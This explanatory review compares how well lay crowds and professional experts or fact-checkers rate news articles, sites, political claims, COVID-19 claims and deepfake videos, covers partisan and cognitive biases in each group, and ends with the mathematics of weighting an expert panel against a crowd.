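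With three experts per group, one unusual person could have shifted the results. The scientist who agreed least with the others worked partly in economics. The researchers found the journalists through personal networks, and none of them specialised in science. Explaining a rating was optional, and the experts gave reasons for fewer than half of theirs. The gap of about 0.15 appeared in both crowds, so it is unlikely to be specific to one of them, but both were compared with the same six experts. A larger panel might show a smaller gap, and the results could be quite different for topics on which scientists disagree.

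Health news offers a small example of how a publisher's reputation can mislead. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) reports that Health Feedback, a network of scientists, rated ten of the most popular health articles of 2018 and gave three of them very low ratings. Two had appeared on websites of dubious origin, but the third was a book excerpt in The Guardian. A reader who judged the articles by their publishers would probably have doubted the first two but trusted the excerpt.

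### Rating the source instead of the article

Reputation is a much better guide when people are rating the publisher itself. For a 2019 paper, the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans, in two surveys, how much they trusted 60 news sites. Some were mainstream outlets, some were "hyperpartisan" sites that gave misleading accounts of real events, and the rest published mostly invented stories. When Democrats' and Republicans' ratings counted equally, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every site of the other two kinds, except Salon in one survey. These balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

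That is far higher than the correlations for individual articles, but most of the agreement came from the very low scores that both groups gave to the bad sites. Nieman Lab notes that the two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. A high overall correlation can hide this disagreement. Suppose fact-checkers rate three mainstream sites 5, 4 and 3 out of 5, the crowd rates them 3, 4 and 3, and both groups give three fake sites a 1. The correlation is 0.90 across all six sites but zero among the mainstream sites.

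A platform can allow for this by using the crowd's scores mainly to separate the least trusted sites from the rest, which the crowd does well. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019), Pennycook and Rand proposed showing the least trusted sites much less often while making little distinction among sites above a certain level of trust.

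Expert ratings are also a more reliable benchmark for sources than for articles. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. They combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 sites. Since different organisations rank sites similarly, Pennycook and Rand's crowd result probably does not depend much on which eight fact-checkers they recruited.

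Pennycook and Rand found that the crowd was much less accurate when they left out people who had never heard of the sites they were rating. Facebook had planned to discard such ratings. Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) quotes Adam Mosseri, then in charge of Facebook's News Feed, as saying that it was "not even worth asking" people whether they trusted a publisher they did not recognise.

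Only about 15% of respondents recognised the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the fake ones, and those who did trusted them far more than other people did. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, Republicans rated the hyperpartisan sites they knew 0.45 on average, higher than the 0.40 they gave familiar mainstream outlets. Democrats rated the hyperpartisan sites they knew 0.38 and familiar mainstream outlets 0.57. According to MIT News, Rand explains the higher trust by saying that people who know fake news sites are mostly people who like them. Reading such a site may also make people trust it more, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

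Not having heard of a site is a useful warning sign because large, established outlets are familiar to most people and fake ones usually are not. But distrusting unfamiliar sites also penalises new ones that are accurate. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing raters some sample articles first. Raters would then judge unfamiliar sites more fairly, but they would have to assess articles, which is harder than quickly judging a site's reputation.

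People might also answer differently if they knew that their ratings had consequences. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, repeated the survey with 984 Americans and told half of them that the results would go to Facebook to help decide which sites its users saw. This group distinguished mainstream from unreliable sites as well as the other half did, although its ratings were slightly more polarised by party. This suggests that ordinary people invited to take part would still give useful ratings. The test did not cover organised campaigns, which the researchers would try to keep out by choosing the raters themselves.

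The remaining differences between crowds and professionals can matter in practice. Celadin, Capraro and colleagues put star ratings of the source next to headlines and found that people became less willing to share false headlines. Ratings from laypeople worked, but ratings from fact-checkers had a stronger effect.

### Political statements and COVID-19 claims

People are less able to judge a politician's statement by its publisher. PolitiFact grades such statements on a six-step scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True". In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, the experiment on American and Australian politicians from the previous section, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) tested whether laypeople could reproduce such grades. The 120 American statements came from PolitiFact and the 60 Australian ones from ABC Fact Check, which uses three grades. Ten American workers judged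 each statement on a three-step scale, another ten on a six-step scale and another ten on a scale from 0 to 100. Each worker had to supply a link as evidence, and the search engine excluded both fact-checkers' websites.

The crowd could not reproduce PolitiFact's six grades. Its average scores almost never showed a statistically significant difference between statements one or two grades apart. Even between "Pants on Fire" and "True", the difference was significant in only four of six tests. When the researchers merged the six grades into two, counting "Half True" as true, the crowd's averages differed clearly on all three scales.

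This supports using a crowd for a rough verdict, but the improvement is partly due to sample size. Each original grade had only 20 statements, whereas each merged group had 60, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. Even when the averages of two groups clearly differ, many verdicts on individual statements can still be wrong.

The workers' ratings were very noisy. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13, and the average scores that one statement received on two different scales correlated at only 0.35 to 0.6. The researchers concluded that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. However, random error alone could produce correlations this low. If two individual raters correlate at *ρ*, the averages of two separate crowds of *k* raters should correlate at

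*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten raters and *ρ* = 0.1, this gives 0.53, so two crowds using the same scale might have agreed no better. With fifty raters it would be 0.85, so larger crowds might have distinguished between some neighbouring grades.

More raters would probably not help a crowd distinguish "Pants on Fire" claims from "False" ones, since the two received almost the same scores on every scale. PolitiFact reserves "Pants on Fire" for false claims that are also ridiculous, and a crowd can recognise that a claim is untrue without agreeing with PolitiFact that it is ridiculous.

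The choice of scale affected how many workers passed the quality checks more than it affected accuracy. On the 0-to-100 scale, 22% of workers failed the checks, compared with 12% on the three-step scale. This is consistent with earlier work. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) summarises that work as showing that workers prefer scales with fewer steps.

The way the researchers combined the answers made more difference. The mean worked better than the median or the most common answer, which ignored useful information. If six of ten workers call a statement "False" (1 on a scale from 0 to 5) and the other four call it "Pants on Fire" (0), the mean is 0.6. If the other four call it "True" (5) instead, the mean is 2.6. The most common answer is "False" in both cases.

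In the later COVID-19 study, Roitero and colleagues used 60 PolitiFact claims from February to early April 2020, ten for each grade, and again collected ten judgements of each claim. This time, the workers also had to write at least 15 words of justification. They agreed somewhat better, with values of 0.15 to 0.3. The crowd's average still did not separate grades one or two steps apart, but it separated all those three or more steps apart. It also reliably separated the grades when the researchers merged them into two or three groups.

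Individual workers did about as well as random guessing at naming the exact grade. They matched PolitiFact's label 13% to 21% of the time, depending on their political views, while guessing among six grades would give about 17%. Averaging ten of these judgements still gave a useful rough ranking, so many of the errors must have been small or in opposite directions.

Some of the crowd's knowledge probably came from professional fact-checkers. The search engine hid PolitiFact but not other fact-checkers, and nearly one in five links that workers gave as evidence led to Snopes or FactCheck.org. In an earlier study that did not hide PolitiFact, about 73% of workers used its website. Finding and repeating an existing fact-check is useful, but a crowd's accuracy when it does this does not show how well it would judge a claim that no professional has checked.

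The researchers repeated the COVID-19 task three times over four months, with new and returning workers, and *In Crowd Veritas* reports that the judgements improved over time. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to comparing early and late ratings of the same claims, and it supports the idea that new claims are harder to judge. It doesn't show whether workers understood the subject better by then or had more published fact-checks to find.

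The COVID-19 benchmark came from PolitiFact's journalists. The climate study gives some reason to doubt that a crowd that agrees with journalists would agree as closely with doctors.

### Deepfake videos

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording that AI has generated or altered. Whether someone has altered a video is a matter of fact, so researchers can score a crowd against the right answer instead of an expert's opinion. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, took 48 videos from each of two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. In each set, 12 were authentic and 36 had altered sound, altered pictures or both. Ten people judged each video. The AV-Deepfake1M clips typically lasted seven seconds, and the Trusted Media Challenge clips nearly a minute.

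| | Short clips | Longer clips |
|---|---|---|
| Altered videos missed by individuals | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Altered videos missed by majority vote | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Authentic videos wrongly flagged by individuals | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Authentic videos wrongly flagged by majority vote | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Majority voting reduced false alarms but made the crowd miss more deepfakes. Voting strengthens whichever answer most people give, and for many of the altered videos that answer was "authentic", so a larger crowd would not help with those videos. If each person had a 54.7% chance of missing any altered short clip, a majority vote of ten people, with ties counted as authentic, would miss about 73% of them, almost exactly the actual rate. The same calculation for the longer clips gives 29%, well below the actual 44%, evidently because some of those videos fooled most viewers and others fooled very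 few.

The researchers also tried giving more weight to people who had judged other videos correctly, using a method called Dempster–Shafer aggregation, which treats an unreliable person's vote as mostly uncertainty. The share of deepfakes missed fell to 63.9% for the short clips and 33.3% for the longer ones, but the false alarm rate rose to 25% and 16.7%. Neither change in overall accuracy was statistically significant. Each person judged four videos, so their weight for any one video was based on only three other answers.

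Some workers may have started with the sound off, because the instructions did not tell them to turn it on before the first video. The researchers did not test forensic experts or detection software on the same videos, so the experiment cannot show which would have done better. It does show that a crowd's verdict of "authentic" deserves little trust. Of the 37 short clips that the majority called authentic, 26 were fakes, although this share would be lower in a set where fewer than three quarters of the videos were altered.

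A verdict of "altered" is more useful. People who flagged one of the longer clips usually pointed to nearly the same moment in it, which could save an expert time.

### Which source does better on which claims

Where the table names a crowd and experts together, the studies found little difference between them for that task.

| Type of claim | Better-performing source | Strength of the evidence |
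|---|---|---|
| Climate articles, judged on evidence and accuracy | Several scientists; about 15 laypeople roughly match one | Weak: 50 articles and three scientists, who also provided the benchmark |
| Climate articles, judged by journalists' standards | Crowd of about 15 or journalists | Weak to moderate: two crowds agree, but only three journalists |
| News sites, mainstream against unreliable | Balanced crowd or fact-checkers | Strong for well-known American sites: three surveys of about 1,000 people each |
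| News sites, ranking of mainstream outlets | Fact-checkers | Moderate: crowds and fact-checkers disagree, with fact-checkers as the benchmark |
| General news articles | Fact-checkers, slightly; a crowd that searches for evidence can match one | Moderate: Allen and colleagues and two other experiments, with results that vary by article and task |
| Political statements, roughly true or false | Fact-checkers; a crowd gives a usable first estimate | Moderate: 180 statements from two countries, but noisy ratings |
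| Political statements, exact grade | Fact-checkers | Moderate: crowds of ten could not separate neighbouring grades |
| COVID-19 claims, roughly true or false | Fact-checkers; a crowd gives a usable first estimate | Weak to moderate: 60 claims, no medical benchmark, and some workers relied on existing fact-checks |
| Deepfake videos | Unknown; crowds miss many fakes | Moderate for the crowd's weakness, none for a comparison with experts |

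## Biases in lay and expert ratings

Adding raters averages out random error but not the biases they share, so the source and direction of those biases matter. Among the sources of bias in laypeople, researchers have studied politics most.

### Partisanship in the crowd

In 2021, Twitter (now X) started Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, which let users write notes on posts they thought misleading and rate one another's notes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand analysed the early data in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). Users were more likely to write critical notes about posts from the other political side, and more likely to rate notes written by the other side as unhelpful. The politics of the people involved predicted both decisions much better than the content of the posts and notes did.

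The users may still have been right about the posts. According to MIT Sloan, Rand's business school, fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged posts, and 86% of these were called misleading by at least one fact-checker. That standard is easy to meet, though, because if three fact-checkers each flagged half of the posts at random, about 88% would be flagged by at least one of them.

Averaging partisan ratings can favour the larger side. Suppose that liberals and conservatives write equally good notes, and that people on each side approve of 80% of their own side's notes and 40% of the other side's. With 70 liberals and 30 conservatives rating, liberals' notes get 68% approval and conservatives' notes get 52%. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this 16-point gap. Giving each side equal weight removes it, because both kinds of note then get 60%, but this works only if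 the two biases are the same size. If conservatives approved of just 20% of liberals' notes, equal weights would put conservatives' notes ahead by 60% to 50%.

Making raters look at evidence also reduces political disagreement. Resnick and colleagues correlated the average ratings of eighteen liberals with those of eighteen conservatives. On political articles from Facebook's list, the correlation was 0.69 when people only read the article, 0.81 when they searched for evidence and 0.79 when they reviewed shared links. On the non-political articles, it was 0.90 without research, 0.93 with searching and 0.98 with shared links. On the popular daily articles from Godel's study, it barely changed (0.83, 0.83 and 0.85). Research therefore increased agreement most where it had been lowest, but some disagreement remained.

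### Believing too much or too little

In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, which is also a chapter of *In Crowd Veritas*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) looked for biases beyond party politics. They explored existing crowd judgements for patterns, then collected new ones to test the resulting hypotheses. They measured both the mean error, which keeps the sign of each error, and the mean absolute error, which ignores it. Someone who rates two statements one step too high and two others one step too low has a mean absolute error of 1 but a mean error of 0, because the errors cancel when averaged. For someone who rates all four one step too high, both are 1.

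The workers generally rated statements as more truthful than the experts did. Their errors also varied with their belief in science, their overconfidence and their reliance on the affect heuristic (judging something by how one feels about it). Some of these biases occasionally made judgements more accurate. For example, a worker who is usually too generous might rate a false statement lower because they dislike the politician who made it.

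*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites evidence of the opposite bias, towards disbelief. In a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay of 67 experimental articles, people were worse at recognising true news than false news. The two results need not conflict, because a politician's half-truth is easier to accept than an invented headline, and people may also become more suspicious when they know that some of the items are fake. Still, a platform cannot assume that its crowd is too generous. A cutoff that corrects for generosity, like the one in Allen's headline study, could increase the errors of a crowd that is too suspicious.

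A note's style may also affect how people rate it. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) used software to detect 23 persuasion techniques in about two million Community Notes. The number of techniques in a note had almost no relation to how helpful users found it (a correlation of 0.04), but some individual techniques were related to ratings. Notes that exaggerated the consequences of something tended to get higher ratings. When notes with and without this technique were paired at random, the note with it had the higher rating more often, by a margin of 25.5 percentage points. Notes with patriotic appeals tended to get lower ratings, by a margin of 14.2 points. Notes with and without a technique may also have differed in topic or quality, so these figures do not show that the wording itself affected ratings. Professional fact-checks did not use fewer of these techniques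 overall than Community Notes did.

*In Crowd Veritas* reviews possible countermeasures to cognitive biases and outlines a rating procedure that takes them into account. The outline is a sensible starting point, but it does not show how much error the procedure would remove.

### Avoiding hard claims

In most experiments, researchers decide which items each person rates, but volunteers on a platform can skip items that look like hard work. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether volunteers do this. They used 2,250 vaccine-related posts on X from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. They then asked 382 Americans how believable each claim was and how difficult it would be to check.

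Posts that people judged very easy to check had a 9.3% chance of getting a note that raters found helpful enough for X to display, compared with 5.0% for posts judged very difficult. Users proposed notes for hard claims as often as for easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard claims. Each step up the five-point difficulty scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for the best note. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not rise, so raters seem to have skipped these notes rather than disagreed.

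The claims that were harder to check were more convincing. On average, people rated the easiest claims to check 1.70 out of 5 for believability, and the hardest 2.80. About one in nine easily checked posts got a public note, compared with one in 22 posts that were both plausible and hard to check.

The researchers attribute this to an aversion to effort, but they did not measure effort directly. Notes on harder claims contained fewer links, and raters more often said that these notes missed key points, so some may have deserved to fail. A language model used to check all the posts did not rate the harder ones as more likely to be true, but it was less confident about them. Each post had only two survey raters, who agreed very little about difficulty, but that kind of noise usually hides a relationship rather than creating one. The pattern is therefore fairly convincing, while aversion to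 effort is a plausible but unproven explanation.

Averaging ratings doesn't help when nobody rates a claim. Wack and colleagues suggest sending plausible, neglected claims to professional fact-checkers, giving raters more credit for difficult work, and prompting experienced raters to look at stalled notes, but they did not test these ideas. Raters might also need better information about what matters. Wack and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Jalbert and Wack in which laypeople preferred to remove implausible content, although only removing plausible content reduced belief in conspiracies.

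### Choosing whether to take part

The people who rate a claim differ from those who could have rated it, partly because rating takes effort. They also differ in their politics, as the Birdwatch data show, and the direction of this political skew can change from one service to the next. Wack and Warren report earlier research on people who asked AI assistants to check posts on X, in which Grok's users were more often Republicans and Perplexity's more often Democrats.

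Giving the two parties equal weight only partly solves this. If mainly the angriest Democrats and Republicans volunteer, a balanced average represents two angry minorities. Their biases may cancel out on some posts, but this isn't guaranteed. A platform could instead invite people at random and assign them posts, as researchers do in experiments. It would probably have to pay them, since they couldn't choose posts that interest them.

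Martel argues in the MIT Sloan release that partisanship also gives people a good incentive to fact-check. If a platform stopped volunteers from checking their opponents' posts, its crowd might be less biased but produce far fewer checks, unless people became much more eager to correct their own side.

### When searching for evidence backfires

Requiring Resnick's lay raters to search online brought their ratings closer to those of journalists and to one another's. But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In five experiments, they compared people's verdicts on popular recent articles with and without an online search. Experiments 1 and 5 compared separate groups, while the other three asked the same people before and after searching.

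The table shows how much searching changed the share of verdicts that called an article true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles from low-quality sites | True articles from mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Within two days of publication | +5.7 | +10.5 | +4.5 |
| 2. Within two days of publication | +7.1 | +8.1 | −2.4 (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles, months later | +6.6 | +11.5 | No clear change |
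| 4. COVID-19 articles, within three days | +6.7 | +8.5 | No clear change |
| 5. Search required and tracked, within three days | +10.7 | +23 | +9.1 |

Belief in false articles rose in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed to "false or misleading".

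But belief in true articles from low-quality sites rose even more in all five experiments. Searching seems to have weakened people's distrust of dubious publishers, more so when the story was true. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers did not set out to make this comparison and some of the differences are small.

Resnick's team measured correlation, which can improve when belief in true articles rises more than belief in false ones. Searching can therefore make more people believe a false article while making the crowd better at ranking false articles below true ones. This may explain most of the apparent conflict between the findings on searching. It also fits the large benefit of searching that the team found for articles from non-mainstream sites.

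A platform can miss false articles if it keeps its old cutoff after raters start searching. Suppose false articles average 3.0 on a seven-point scale, true ones average 4.0, and the platform labels anything below 3.5. If searching raises the averages to 3.6 and 5.0, the two groups are further apart, but the typical false article no longer gets a label. A cutoff of 4.3 would fix this. Neither team tested such a correction for searching.

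The two studies differ in other ways. Resnick's raters were carefully screened, and they searched the same way as the journalists who provided the benchmark, so some of the extra agreement may have come from reading the same pages. The age of the articles probably matters less than one might expect, since the effect on false articles was about as large months later.

The quality of the search results seems to matter a lot. In the fifth experiment, Aslett's team recorded the results people saw and identified unreliable sites using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites. Belief in false articles was higher among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison was not randomised, because people chose their own search terms.

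The search terms people used often led them to unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable result, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets do not use the phrase, so searching for it mostly returns sites that do.

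If all the raters in a crowd paste the same headline into a search engine, they find the same bad pages and make the same mistake. It might help to tell raters to describe the claim in their own words, or to train them to look up a source's reputation. Aslett's team think such training is promising but needs more testing.

Searching does not always make misinformation seem more credible. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people's credibility ratings of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. The videos' claims may have been easier to look up than those in the articles Aslett used, but the different result could also be due to the participants or the much smaller sample.

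### Disagreement between fact-checking organisations

Fact-checking organisations rarely contradict each other, partly because they rarely check the same claim. Lee and colleagues compared Snopes and PolitiFact and report in an appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, that only 6.4% of the claims matched. The single real contradiction arose because the two organisations read one word differently. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023) explains that PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim Mostly False.

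*Fact checking* summarises a study by Chloe Lim that compared 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact with 325 by The Washington Post. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of these (64%) and the same or a similar rating to 71 (92%). *Fact checking* also cites a more critical study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser, which found substantial differences in both the questions fact-checkers asked and the answers they gave.

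Agreement is lower when fact-checkers cannot choose what to check. In a study cited by Wack and Warren, three hired fact-checkers judged 188 posts that X users had asked an AI assistant about, and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Aslett's team report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for their fact-checkers. Fact-checking organisations can drop claims that are too vague to settle, so a claim that two of them publish on is probably unusually clear. Their high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of how reliably they would judge a random post.

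Some of the disagreement among fact-checkers is random, so averaging several ratings helps. Researchers can also check whether their results depend on articles with close verdicts. Aslett's team repeated their analysis using only the articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their mind. Searching still increased belief in them, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments retested this way.

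### Which claims get checked

The choice of which claims to check introduces a bias even if every verdict is correct. According to *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, from the Reporters' Lab, many American voters live in "fact deserts", where no local organisation checks political claims. National fact-checkers fill some of the gaps, but they focus on high-profile races and on state politicians with ambitions for higher office.

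Suppose two parties each make 20 false claims, and fact-checkers investigate ten from one party and five from the other. The fact-checkers' published record will show twice as many falsehoods for the first party, although both made the same number. Averaging the verdicts of more fact-checkers would not help, because the unchecked claims would still be missing. A random sample of claims would fix the comparison, but the fact-checkers would spend much of their time on trivial or plainly true statements.

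Fact-checkers also publish few favourable verdicts. Wack and Warren report that "True" and "Mostly True" made up only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's in the data that Lee's team collected. Fact-checkers look for suspicious claims, most of which one would expect to be wrong, so these low shares don't show that fact-checkers are too harsh.

People also doubt many things that are true. Wack and Warren collected posts from early 2026 that users of X had asked its AI assistant, Grok, to verify. Grok gave a clear true-or-false verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those true. A second AI system, Perplexity, reviewed a sample. Excluding the claims it couldn't settle, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Posts that people ask about are not a random sample of doubtful claims, but people clearly want true claims confirmed, and fact-checkers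 mostly do not do this.

Community Notes cannot meet it either, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren's collection nevertheless includes 2,981 notes that users wrote to confirm posts. X says it plans to make such notes eligible for display. Not displaying them may have side effects, since earlier experiments cited by Wack and Warren found that labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones.

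The shortage of true verdicts also distorts tests of crowds. If everything below "Mostly True" counted as untrue, a rater who called every claim untrue would be right on 89% of a random sample of PolitiFact's verdicts. Researchers can avoid this by choosing equal numbers of claims for each verdict, as Roitero's team did with COVID-19 claims, and by reporting accuracy on true and false claims separately.

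### The charge of political lean

Critics on the American right say that fact-checkers favour Democrats. In the ratings that Resnick and colleagues collected, journalists agreed more with liberal laypeople than with conservative ones. This could be because the journalists and liberals shared a political leaning or because the liberals were better informed.

Among people who only read the articles, between three and four liberals matched one journalist, while eighteen conservatives were not enough to match one. Among people who searched for evidence, between five and six conservatives were enough. A few minutes of searching should not have made such a difference if conservatives had disagreed with journalists only because of their values. This favours the explanation that they lacked information, but not decisively, because search engines often lead to mainstream news sites. The conservatives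 may therefore have moved towards what journalists believe rather than towards the truth.

Another possibility is that Republicans get more bad verdicts because they share more misinformation. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, 5.9% of the links that Republican politicians posted from 2016 to 2018 led to untrustworthy sites, rising to 11.3% from 2020 to 2022. For Democrats, the share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. Experts decided which sites were untrustworthy, so their biases could have affected these figures. The politically balanced crowd in Pennycook and Rand's study gave low scores to much the same kind of site, which makes this less likely, but that agreement may not extend to individual claims.

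Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided using experts. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes that users had proposed on X between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and the researchers took publication as a sign that the post was misleading.

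Republicans wrote 60% of the posts with a proposed note and 70% of those with a published one. Republicans therefore had 2.3 times as many posts with published notes as Democrats did. This is because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to be published (10.4%, compared with 6.8%).

Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often* suggests that Democrats use notes as a political weapon. This could explain why users propose more notes on Republicans' posts, but it doesn't explain well why those notes are also more likely to be published, since notes written for political advantage should fail more often. For instance, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were published. Posting volume doesn't explain the difference either, because Democrats had written more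 of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts than Republicans had.

Other objections are stronger. A note is published only if somebody writes a convincing one and enough people rate it, so a post without a published note may still be inaccurate. Wack and colleagues describe an aversion to hard claims, which would exaggerate the gap if Republicans' misleading posts were more often crude and easy to refute. The ratio also depends on how the researchers identified each poster's party. It was 1.7 with one method alone and 2.1 with another. They used the first method for the random sample of posts, so 1.7 is the fairer figure to compare with that sample.

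What counts as disagreement is also in doubt. X's algorithm infers the main division among raters from their past ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared this division with established political dimensions in 13 countries, because politics in many places has more than one dimension. The problem is probably smaller in the United States, which has two large parties, but the American result may not hold elsewhere.

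The evidence suggests that fact-checkers' bias does not explain the whole difference in verdicts between the parties. Renault and colleagues found a similar difference in a system that does not rely on fact-checkers, so a larger number of bad verdicts for Republicans does not prove bias. But their finding does not show that fact-checkers treat individual claims fairly. A more direct test would give fact-checkers similar claims from both parties, or the same claim under different politicians' names, and compare the verdicts. If fact-checkers did share a political lean, adding more fact-checkers with the same views would not remove it.

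### When the crowd corrects the experts

All these expert biases are a problem when researchers use experts as the benchmark. If journalists misjudge an article and conservative laypeople judge it correctly, the laypeople's correct ratings count as errors. A platform that selected raters by their agreement with journalists would drop some of the people most likely to catch the journalists' mistakes.

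For true-or-false verdicts, a short formula shows how much this can matter. Let *a* be the share of claims on which the crowd agrees with the experts, *e* the share that the experts get wrong, and *x* the share that both get wrong. The crowd is right where the two agree and are correct, which is *a* − *x*, and also where it disagrees with a mistaken expert, which is *e* − *x*. Its true accuracy is therefore

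*a* + *e* − 2*x*

How often a crowd agrees with experts does not determine how accurate it is, because experts also make mistakes. Suppose that a crowd agrees with the experts on 83% of claims and that the experts are wrong on 10%. If the crowd makes none of the same mistakes, it is right on 93% of claims, compared with the experts' 90%. If it makes all of them, it is right on only 73%.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem because their answers do not depend on anyone's opinion. Soprano and colleagues, for example, knew which of their videos had been altered. Researchers can also insert errors into accurate articles, use claims that an official record settles, or ask about events whose outcome will soon be known. Such benchmarks are useful for testing whether people notice false facts, but less so for testing whether they recognise a misleading impression, since a misleading article can contain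 only accurate facts.

Published Community Notes, which Renault's team used, are also independent of professional fact-checkers. But they are not a neutral standard for scoring a crowd's judgements, because a crowd produced them, and a crowd with the same blind spots would score well.

Reviewing the disagreements works for a wider range of claims. Suppose a crowd and a group of fact-checkers give true-or-false verdicts on 1,000 claims and disagree about 170. New reviewers, ideally from both political sides, examine the evidence without knowing who gave which verdict. They side with the fact-checkers on 120 claims and with the crowd on 50. The fact-checkers were therefore right about 70 more claims than the crowd, which makes their accuracy 7 percentage points higher. The other 830 claims do not affect this difference, because the two groups were either both right or both wrong on each.

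To estimate how accurate each group is, the reviewers also have to check some of the claims on which the groups agreed. If they check a random 100 of these 830 claims and find four mistakes, there are probably about 33 mistakes in all. The crowd would then be right on 847 of the 1,000 claims and the fact-checkers on 917. Treating the fact-checkers' ratings as correct would have put the crowd's accuracy at 83% and the fact-checkers' at 100%.

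The reviewers can be wrong too, especially if they share the fact-checkers' training and sources. They should have more time and better evidence, such as original documents or data that appeared after the first verdicts. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss any mistake that the crowd, the fact-checkers and the public all share.

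## Weighting an expert panel against a crowd

Experts and laypeople make partly different mistakes, so an average of the two panels can be more accurate than either panel alone. The gain in accuracy depends on how the panels are weighted. In the pay-raise example, counting all 23 people equally gave a verdict of 3.3, while giving each panel half the weight gave 2.6. Economists face the same problem when they combine two forecasts of one quantity. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard solution to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

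### The best weight for two panels

Suppose that neither panel is too generous or too harsh on average, or that the platform has already corrected for this. Let *V*<sub>E</sub> be the error variance of the experts' average rating, meaning its mean squared distance from the truth over many claims, and let *V*<sub>C</sub> be the same for the crowd. The covariance *k* is positive if the two panels tend to err in the same direction on the same claims. If the experts get weight *w* and the crowd gets 1 − *w*, the error variance of the combined rating is

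*w*²*V*<sub>E</sub> + (1 − *w*)²*V*<sub>C</sub> + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*k*

This is a U-shaped curve in *w*. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, which gives the best expert weight:

*w* = (*V*<sub>C</sub> − *k*) / (*V*<sub>E</sub> + *V*<sub>C</sub> − 2*k*)

Putting this weight back into the first expression gives the smallest variance that a weighted average can reach:

(*V*<sub>E</sub>*V*<sub>C</sub> − *k*²) / (*V*<sub>E</sub> + *V*<sub>C</sub> − 2*k*)

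If *k* is larger than the smaller of the two variances, the less accurate panel gets a negative weight. If that panel is the crowd, a claim is rated more credible when the crowd doubts it. A platform would probably rather ignore the crowd than have to explain this.

Each panel's error variance is its shared-bias variance plus its random-error variance divided by the number of raters. Suppose experts have a shared-bias variance of 0.2 and a random-error variance of 1, while laypeople have 0.5 and 4. One expert has an error variance of 0.2 + 1/1 = 1.2, and a panel of twenty laypeople has 0.5 + 4/20 = 0.7.

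Six laypeople have a variance of 1.17, which is enough to beat one expert. Three experts have a variance of 0.53, and it takes more than 120 laypeople to beat them. No crowd can match four experts, whose variance is 0.45, because the laypeople's variance never falls below 0.5.

The table shows the error variance when one expert and twenty laypeople rate the same claims.

| Method | Unrelated errors (*k* = 0) | Related errors (*k* = 0.2) |
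|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Twenty laypeople alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All 21 people counted equally | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Half the weight to each panel | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Best weights | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The best weight for the expert is 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 when the errors are unrelated and 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 when *k* is 0.2. Counting everyone equally gives the expert a weight of 0.05, which makes little use of what the expert knows.

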